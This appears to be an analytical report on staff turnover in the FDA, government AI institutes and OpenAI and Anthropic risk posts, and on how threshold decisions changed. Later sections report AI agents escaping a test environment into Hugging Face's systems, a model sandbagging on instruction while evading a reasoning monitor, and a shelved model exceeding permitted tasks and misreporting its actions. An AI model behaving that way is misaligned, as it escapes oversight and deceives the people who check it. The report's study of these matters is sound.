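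As with Mississippi's ambulance crews, a count of departures doesn't show how much experience the drug center lost. Pazdur had worked at the FDA for 26 years when it announced his appointment as director on November 11, 2025, according to HHS's *Longtime FDA Innovator Appointed as Director* (2025). Within weeks, he announced his retirement. His successor, Høeg, was a physician and epidemiologist who had been advising the commissioner's office. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA appoints another new CDER director, selecting Dr Tracy Beth Høeg* noted her limited experience of regulating medicines. Davis had been the center's deputy director for about a year before he took over, so he had at least seen his predecessors make some of their decisions.

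The biologics center had an opportunity for an orderly handover. Prasad had taken a one-year leave from his university, so the agency could expect him to go. AABB's *Katherine Szarama Named Acting CBER Director* (2026) reports that Szarama had joined as his deputy in December 2025. That gave them several months together. But she lost the acting director's job after the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. Her replacement, Karim Mikhail, had spent more than two decades at the drug company Merck and had joined the FDA as an adviser in 2025, according to AABB's *Szarama Departs CBER; Karim Mikhail Named Acting Director* (2026). Szarama stayed at the agency (PharmTech, 2026), so Mikhail could still ask her about earlier decisions.

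Experienced reviewers could preserve much of an FDA center's institutional memory when its directors change, but the agency lost thousands of employees in 2025. It still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

Leadership of the two centers may now be settling. The administration made Davis and Mikhail permanent directors on September 8, which an analyst said should ease fears of further turmoil (Jensen, 2026, *FDA gains ‘continuity’ as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders*). The commissioner's post is less settled. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on December 1 that some analysts doubted the agency would have a full-time chief again during Trump's second term.

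### Did the FDA's standard of evidence change?

Two disputes at the biologics center show how hard it is to separate the effect of a new leader from other causes. In late 2024, when Marks was director, the biotechnology company uniQure said it had agreed with the FDA on a faster route to approval for AMT-130, its gene therapy for Huntington's disease. The main evidence would be a small early trial comparing treated patients with records of similar untreated patients. In November 2025, when Prasad was director, uniQure announced that the FDA no longer considered this comparison adequate. The company said it was surprised, given what the FDA had told it before.

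Such comparisons are open to a sound scientific objection, because patients who join a trial may differ from those in the records, and patients who know they have been treated may do better for that reason alone. Marks's center presumably knew this too. The agency's change of position more plausibly reflects a different decision criterion, since Prasad had criticized drug approvals based on weak evidence for years before joining the government. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the company could remind the agency of its earlier position.

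The other dispute was over Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine, which the center refused to review in February 2026. Prasad objected in a letter that the main trial had compared the vaccine with a standard flu shot instead of the best one available for older people. Moderna complained that the agency had accepted the trial's design in advance. About a week later, after meeting the company, the FDA agreed to review the application, with Moderna seeking different types of approval for different age groups. Prasad was director throughout, so a reversal at an agency with high turnover isn't necessarily caused by that turnover.

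Prasad also changed the agency's standards openly. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA names acting director of vaccines and biologics center* lists a cut in the number of trials required for drug approval from two to one, a new system of priority reviews and a new framework for COVID-19 vaccines. Requiring fewer trials loosened the standard, but the vaccine framework demanded more evidence for healthy younger people, so it would be misleading to call him simply stricter or more lenient than Marks.

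A deliberate policy is more likely than a director's personal criterion to be announced publicly, to cover every similar application and to stay in force after its author leaves. The trial requirement and the vaccine framework look like policy. The uniQure dispute looks more like a difference between directors, though a general decision to demand stronger evidence for gene therapies would have produced the same result.

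Two complaints can't show that the agency as a whole became stricter. Companies have a financial interest in describing a refusal as a broken promise, and those with successful applications have little reason to complain. A better test would count all the decisions under each director and compare similar products, but short tenures make that difficult. Suppose a center decides 60 major applications a year and normally refuses one in ten. A director who serves for six months would decide about 30 and refuse about three. Even if the standard doesn't change, there is about a 7 percent chance that the director will refuse six or more, at least twice the usual number. Pazdur served for only a few weeks, so counting decisions from that period would be almost useless.

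### Who has led the government's AI testers?

In 2023, the American and British governments each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Their leaders have less direct power than a drug regulator's, and EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* notes that the American institute lacked direct regulatory authority. In corporate terms, the institutes are closer to a risk function than a risk owner. A change of leader could affect which dangers they test for and how strongly they warn about them, even if someone else decides whether to release the model.

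| Institute | Leader | Time in post |
|---|---|---|
| US | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 |
| US | Chris Fall | April to July 2026 |
| US | Arvind Raman (acting) | From July 2026 |
| UK | Oliver Ilott | 2023 to 2025 |
| UK | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Autumn 2025 to summer 2026 |
| UK | Henry de Zoete | Named in August 2026 |

The 14 months between Kelly and Fall are the least well documented. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, introduced CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, rather than a director. This suggests, but does not prove, that CAISI had no director at the time.

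The next appointment was also disorderly. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, first chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, but changed its mind while he was preparing to start, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It then appointed Fall, a former Energy Department official who had most recently spent nearly four years at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk. Three months later, while the institute was still working on its standards, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had resigned.

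Raman then took charge of CAISI in addition to his main job. He had become director of NIST only on June 30 and was still leading both organizations in September, according to ANSI (2026), the American standards body. CAISI's leader therefore has authority over its parent agency, NIST, but he has to divide his time between the two and was new to both.

The British institute's leadership changed too, but more of the people involved stayed close to it. Ilott, its founding director, became interim director general for AI at the institute's parent department in August 2025. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists the institute among his responsibilities there. His successor could therefore consult him, and Ilott still had a reason to help.

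That successor, Beaumont, came from outside the institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Meanwhile, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had begun splitting her time between the institute and a new job as the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the government openly advertised the permanent director's post and chose de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute.

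Both institutes have also changed their emphasis, which makes the effect of turnover harder to isolate. When the Commerce Department renamed the American institute in June 2025, it described the new center as industry's main government contact for testing and research. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's announcement, MacKenzie welcomed this as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. By March 2026, however, NIST's list of aims for the center included spreading American AI through the economy and tracking competition with China. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) interpreted Beaumont's appointment as a further move from safety toward security and defense. But the British institute had adopted its new name months before he arrived, so his appointment may have resulted from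 the shift rather than caused it.

None of this shows whether either institute would judge the same test results differently today. Current staff could find out by reassessing an earlier team's test results for a model without seeing that team's conclusions. If the assessments differed, staff could check whether the cause was a new policy, better knowledge of the risks or simply different people.

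## Who has held the risk posts at AI labs, and for how long?

The government institutes can test a model and warn about it, but the company that built it usually decides whether to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies that name the posts responsible for this decision, and enough is public to estimate how long each person held one. OpenAI has had three heads of preparedness since late 2023, with a long vacancy before the third. Anthropic has had two Responsible Scaling Officers in about the same period, both co-founders.

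### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, covers a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, to carry out cyberattacks and to speed up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

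The process begins with automated tests. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper testing, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

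The chief executive or delegate is therefore the risk owner, and the Safety Advisory Group is part of the risk function. The chief executive can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". But the group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, and models outside the policy do not go through the rest of the process.

Members of the group serve one-year terms. The chief executive or a delegate appoints them and may reappoint them, which OpenAI says preserves "continuity of knowledge and experience" while bringing in "fresh and timely perspectives". The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate.

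This is a reasonable aim, but the rules don't guarantee it. They don't require overlapping terms, a minimum number of returning members, or a briefing from the outgoing chair to the next one. As with the imaginary committee of eight, much depends on whether members leave separately or together, and here one person can replace them all at once. A new chair with a different decision criterion could also change the group's recommendations even if every other member stayed.

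The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be current. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

### Three heads of preparedness and a vacancy

The head of preparedness has led much of the work behind the 2025 decision process but does not appear in it. OpenAI created both the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, ran the team until July 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI then moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change.

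Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) also names Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's safety lead, as one of the executives who oversaw preparedness in this period. Weng left the company in November 2024. In April 2025, Quiñonero Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had left the job three weeks earlier to become an intern on a healthcare team. He later moved to recruiting.

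OpenAI advertised for a new head of its risk team in December 2025, at a base salary of $550,000. The job included running tests, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for about five months.

| Post | Holder | Dates | Time in post | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | By December 2023 to July 2024 | At least 7 months | Moved to another job at OpenAI |
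| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to late March 2025 | About 8 months | Moved to another job at OpenAI |
| | No permanent head | Late March 2025 to February 2026 | 10 to 11 months | |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | About 5 months | Moved to another job at OpenAI |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 | Start date unclear | Left in November 2024 |
| | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | 20 to 24 months | Left |
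| | Saachi Jain | From July 2026, at first as interim | About 5 months by December 2026 | |
| OpenAI, chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal | From about February 2025 | At most about 17 months | Left in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | 2023 to October 2024 | About a year | A fellow co-founder took over |
| | Jared Kaplan | From October 2024 | About 26 months, if still in post | |

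The three heads of preparedness stayed about seven months on average, and none held the post for as long as a Safety Advisory Group member's term. The post had no permanent holder for about a third of the time between December 2023 and the end of July 2026.

These figures make the disruption look somewhat worse than it was. During the vacancy, OpenAI told Obsolete that it had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and divided the preparedness work among several teams. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at the company for five years and was deciding which safeguards a model needed. An experienced person was therefore still in charge of threshold judgments, even though the team that supplied much of the evidence had lost its leader.

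All three heads moved to other jobs inside OpenAI when they left the post, so a successor could still reach them. Scandinaro started more than ten months after Quiñonero Candela had left the post, too late for an ordinary handover, but Quiñonero Candela had been working in recruiting at OpenAI only weeks before Scandinaro started. It is not public whether the two ever discussed old decisions. By then Quiñonero Candela might have forgotten some of the details, and Scandinaro, who came from another lab, would not necessarily have known what to ask.

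### Several exits in one month

The post of head of safety systems was steadier until the summer of 2026. Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng in 2024. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* gives his time in the post as two years, but the figure is closer to 20 months if he started only when Weng left the company. His work included the preparedness tests, so he knew part of what a head of preparedness would know.

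Heidecke's departure in July 2026 came with a reorganization. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems. By mid-August, OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety", without "interim", though it is unclear whether the appointment had become permanent.

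Chen argued that safety staff would now influence models and launches earlier. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research division has less power to delay a product. Gizmodo compared the job to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. It also quoted Chen as saying that, with models arriving more often, "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

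Agarwal left OpenAI in the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. She may still have been chairing the Safety Advisory Group, in which case it lost its chair just as the head of safety systems changed. If she had already handed over the role, her successor could no longer consult her as a colleague. OpenAI's framework doesn't name the group's members, so outsiders can't tell which happened. By the end of July, Scandinaro had also stopped running preparedness.

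The timing is more worrying than any one of these departures. Weng was still at OpenAI when Mądry changed jobs in 2024, and Heidecke and Agarwal were there when Quiñonero Candela changed jobs in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI lost Heidecke and Agarwal within weeks of each other, so neither was there to brief the other's successor. Jain's earlier work at the company must have preserved some of their knowledge, and Scandinaro remained available but had been there for less than six months.

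### Did OpenAI disband the preparedness team?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added that OpenAI called the change streamlining.

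OpenAI disputed this. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. TNW published the denial on August 18 and admitted it should have asked for comment before running the story. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both accounts describe separate leads for separate dangers, and TNW reported that Scandinaro had moved to the narrower subject of AI systems that improve themselves. They differ mainly on whether people who share a manager but work in different groups are still a team. OpenAI had described a similar division of preparedness work in April 2025, so the new arrangement may have been partly a return to the one it used during the vacancy.

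Institutional memory depends more on whether someone follows all the risk areas and remembers how OpenAI judged earlier models than on what the team is called. If the Financial Times was right, no dedicated team had that overview any longer. By OpenAI's account, Jain had it, but after only about a month in the post and with other safety work to manage. TNW pointed out that splitting up the work could have improved the analysis by putting risk specialists next to the engineers who know the models best. But a lead for cyber risks has little reason to learn why OpenAI once discounted a biology test, even though knowing this could help when a cyber test goes wrong in the same way.

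On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in a forthcoming model, so somebody was still applying the thresholds a week after the reported closure.

### The teams OpenAI dissolved earlier

OpenAI had already closed three other safety teams.

- **Superalignment**, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, lasted from 2023 to May 2024. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left the company.
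- **AGI Readiness** ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI. Other departments absorbed his team.
- **Mission Alignment**, which TNW describes as Superalignment's successor, closed in February 2026 after 16 months. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

These teams mostly did research or gave advice, so closing them probably affected release decisions less than a change in the Safety Advisory Group would, but they still held some of the company's memory. In Walsh and Ungson's terms, a team is part of an organization's structure, and closing one leaves colleagues with nowhere to take a particular kind of question. This can happen even if every member stays at the company. After AGI Readiness closed, for example, its former members may still have known the answers, but a new employee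 would have had more trouble finding out whom to ask.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives more formal authority to a single safety post. In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, it promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and the later texts show that every major revision since has kept the post.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 8, 2026, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy where it is unclear and proposes changes to it. The officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. Staff can take such a report to someone else, and a report about the officer must go to at least one board member.

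Anthropic bases its main decisions on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Specialists draft each report, and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans, and give final approval. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect most of the directors. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

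The officer is therefore partly responsible for the risk, unlike the members of OpenAI's advisory group. Sharing the decision also preserves some of its history, because if either the officer or the chief executive leaves, the other still knows how they weighed the last case. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, and an officer may find it hard to hold out against the chief executive. The policy also sets no term for the officer and requires no handover.

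The first officer was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024, when Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced the policy's second version. Kaplan appears to still hold the post, but the July 2026 policy describes the job without naming anyone.

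That second version also made the officer's judgment more important. Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict. In a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that the safeguards now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". A reasoned case can take account of evidence that nobody foresaw, but it leaves more room for a new officer to reach a different conclusion from the same results.

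Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) more often than it has replaced its officer. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, and the numbering suggests four more revisions by July 8. The officer's listed duties were identical in the February and July versions. If Anthropic's decisions shifted in those months, a change in the policy would be a more likely cause than a change of officer.

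### What stayed the same

Sam Altman has been OpenAI's chief executive throughout the period in the table. Unless he delegated the decisions, the company's formal risk owner never changed, and all the turnover was among his advisers. The same is true of Dario Amodei at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, still shows him as chief executive and his co-founder Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. The seven co-founders would together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters.

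This continuity could keep a lab's decision criterion steady, since the same person keeps deciding how much risk to accept, but it probably preserves less of the technical knowledge behind each decision. Like James Beggs at NASA, a chief executive who relies on changing advisers may never hear the details, and may remember a decision but not the doubtful test result behind it. Anthropic's arrangement should reduce this problem, since the officer who shares the final decision also oversees how the policy works in practice.

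The boards also offer some continuity. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, has chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since September 2024, longer than anyone has led preparedness. The committee's other members have changed more. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, it included Altman, Mądry and Weng, and within a year all three had left the committee or the jobs that put them on it. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, has since added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He may remember how the company thought about safety then, but he left before it had a preparedness policy. At Anthropic, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, joined the board in February 2026.

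OpenAI has also often promoted from within. Heidecke had worked there for about three years before becoming head of safety systems, and Agarwal, Glaese and Jain had all worked on safety at the company before their latest roles. An insider already knows the colleagues, the files and probably some of the old arguments. Scandinaro was the only recent appointee from outside, and he had the shortest completed tenure in the table.

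### What the public record leaves out

The dates in the table come largely from press reports and a LinkedIn post, because OpenAI did not publicly announce the first two leadership changes at preparedness when they happened. Other changes may have gone unnoticed. The press has followed departures from OpenAI closely, so Anthropic may appear to have had less turnover partly because fewer people have examined its record. The testers who supply the evidence can also change while the same officer stays for years.

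The biggest gap in the public record is the membership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The group makes the company's threshold judgments, but outsiders can't calculate how many of its members stay from year to year. OpenAI may have lost little institutional memory through the short tenures at preparedness if most of the group has served since 2023, but the table understates the loss if the group has changed as often as the heads of preparedness.

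A list of dates also can't show what a successor learned. An outgoing head may have spent a week explaining old decisions or left only a folder. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. If this single anonymous account is accurate, fewer colleagues could have filled the gaps when a leader left. In the framework it published that same week, OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary of its recommendations, so conditions may have improved.

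Job titles can also be a poor guide to who holds institutional memory. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He had been at the company for three and a half years, longer than the Preparedness team had existed, and had written the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). Like the chief petty officers on the aircraft carriers, he had stayed while the people above him changed. OpenAI still has the reports, but Robinson may have been the only person who had worked on all 12 and knew what each had left out.

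## Have AI labs' threshold decisions changed with the people who make them?

In July 2026 OpenAI replaced its head of safety systems and reorganized the teams around that post. By the end of September it had rated a model Critical for the first time, released that model, and scrapped the next one because it did poorly in safety tests. The change in leadership may have influenced these decisions, but thresholds can also change while the same person is in charge. Anthropic redefined several of its capability thresholds between 2024 and 2026, and it apparently had the same Responsible Scaling Officer from October 2024 onward.

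### How much the policies leave to judgment

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version of the policy, promised clearer guidance on how the company evaluates risk. People still decide whether a model has reached a threshold. For each automated test, staff choose in advance a score that suggests it may have. OpenAI wrote in the framework that the decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

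OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's newest model at the time, describes a biology test whose result depended on the scoring rule. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the warning level is 80 percent. Astra answered 63 percent correctly and refused many of the others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, since a model that declines to answer may still know the answer, and this raised the score to 90 percent, above the warning level. The company had used this cautious rule in earlier reports, so the rule stayed in place after the July departures, and anyone new to the job could have read it there.

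Anthropic described a similar difficulty in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model could not, but Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, as it had promised to do for models this capable whether or not they crossed the threshold.

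Two weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 of its policy that developers might have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It was referring to rival companies, but successive officers at one company could also differ in this way.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's first Critical rating followed a security breach in the summer of 2026, when AI agents it was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it also was not monitoring the model, because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

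Astra, a different model, had no part in the break-in. On August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models High or lower. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

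The framework offers two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model qualified and described some of the evidence:

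- Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

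These results are impressive, but rating them still took judgment. The published examples cover one browser, one operating system and one browser component, and a risk owner who took the word "many" literally could have asked for more before using the top rating. OpenAI gave this doubtful case the stricter rating, though it may have had further evidence that it did not publish.

Despite the rating, OpenAI judged in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to satisfy the framework. It released the model two days later, first to selected organizations and then, within days, to paying customers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Fried reported from the company's press briefing that only a small group of testers would get the model's most powerful hacking abilities at first (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's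 most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI had therefore made two threshold judgments, one about how dangerous the model was and one about whether its safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. There are other safeguards besides these refusals, so the remaining 8.5 percent is not the share of attacks that would succeed. But the framework does not specify what refusal rate is high enough, and a different head of safety might have waited after seeing the same figure.

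The tests may also have become less trustworthy. When researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors on one test, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch such behavior reliably. Astra did this only when instructed, and OpenAI otherwise found it better behaved than its predecessor. Still, someone had to decide how far to trust a low score, including the results behind the ruling that Astra was below High in its ability to speed up AI research.

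### Did OpenAI update its framework first?

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any model reached Critical, but it apparently did not. On August 18, 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it "will evolve" the framework, so the revision was still unfinished. Two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 definition almost word for word, and the system card of September 3 still relied on "our current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers safeguards from training through to release, roughly what the revision was meant to cover, but the 2025 version still seems to be in force.

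The delay mattered because the 2025 framework lists safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones. For Critical models, the company is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, four days before the formal rating. Meanwhile, it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls.

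Whether this complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI "specified" the missing standards. Its August announcements described new rules for isolation, monitoring and security, which could arguably count as those standards. But one could object that a company cannot fill a gap in its own rules with a series of blog posts while work on the model continues.

OpenAI probably did not forget what it said in 2025, even though it had just lost several safety leaders. The statement was in the document that staff were using to judge Astra, and OpenAI announced the rewrite before it made the rating final. The more plausible explanation is that the model arrived before the new rules were ready. As a result, the people in charge had under four weeks between the first warning and the rating to decide what a Critical model required and whether Astra met those requirements. Their predecessors never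 had so much discretion, because no earlier model had reached the part of the policy that OpenAI had left unfinished.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether a model stays within the task it has permission to do, and the other tested whether it reports its own actions accurately.

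This was a different type of decision from the Critical rating because these tests measure how a model tends to behave, while the framework's capability thresholds are based on what it is able to do. The framework treats good behavior as a possible safeguard and allows the argument that a model has shown "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception and similar faults. OpenAI has not published the score that would count as sufficient, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

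OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and rejected its successor 25 days later. As far as is known, the same people held the main posts for both decisions, so a change of leader can't explain why one model passed and the other failed. The difference in test results can explain it, and suggests that the new leadership was distinguishing between models instead of blocking or approving everything.

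The previous leaders might not have made the same decision. In August, after the July changes, OpenAI said that it required stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. It also introduced tests that a model had to pass before employees could use it widely. GPT-6.1 may have failed a standard that did not exist in June. The new leaders arrived at almost the same time as the Hugging Face break-in, and either could have led to that standard.

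If the bar is now "no worse than the last model", it could tighten or loosen with each release. NASA compared each new sign of O-ring damage with damage it had already accepted, so its standard loosened as the damage grew. A lab that compares each candidate with its best-behaved released model would tighten its standard whenever it released a better one. But a single exception would remove that benefit if the next comparison started from the worse model. Jain's explanation is consistent with such a rule but doesn't prove that OpenAI has one.

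Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection also applies to turnover, because when a company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results, its next head of safety could lower the threshold without anyone outside knowing.

### Anthropic's thresholds moved too

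Anthropic is a useful comparison because Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who share its main safety decisions, apparently stayed in their posts while its Responsible Scaling Policy went from version 2.0 in October 2024 to 3.3 in May 2026.

Anthropic introduced version 2.0 when it changed officers, so the dates cannot separate Kaplan's influence from the effect of a year's experience with the first policy. The new version relaxed some requirements, including extending the testing interval from three months to six after Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic's reason was that rushing makes the tests worse, which is sensible, although changing a rule soon after missing it deserves some suspicion. Version 2.0 also widened an escape clause. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, explains that the original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only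 in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The new clause could apply whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

The later changes are easier to interpret. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split the AI research threshold in two.

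In May 2025, version 2.2 changed a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, the protection against theft that Anthropic requires for models above certain thresholds. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, and the amendment extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. But employees with access are among the people best placed to steal a model, and narrowing the standard made it easier to meet without adding any protection. A company that can't stop such people may be right to admit it, but the admission would have been more useful with a plan for the remaining risk.

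In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low. It also moved some of the strongest security measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

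That second argument implies that the harm a company would suffer from a "yes" can bias a threshold judgment, whoever makes it. OpenAI's framework creates less pressure to say "no" if the company can declare a model Critical and still release it two days later, but the delay to Astra was expensive enough that some pressure must remain.

GovAI's main worry about the rewrite was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies in response. It was less alarmed than some critics because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and it preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. It noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards.

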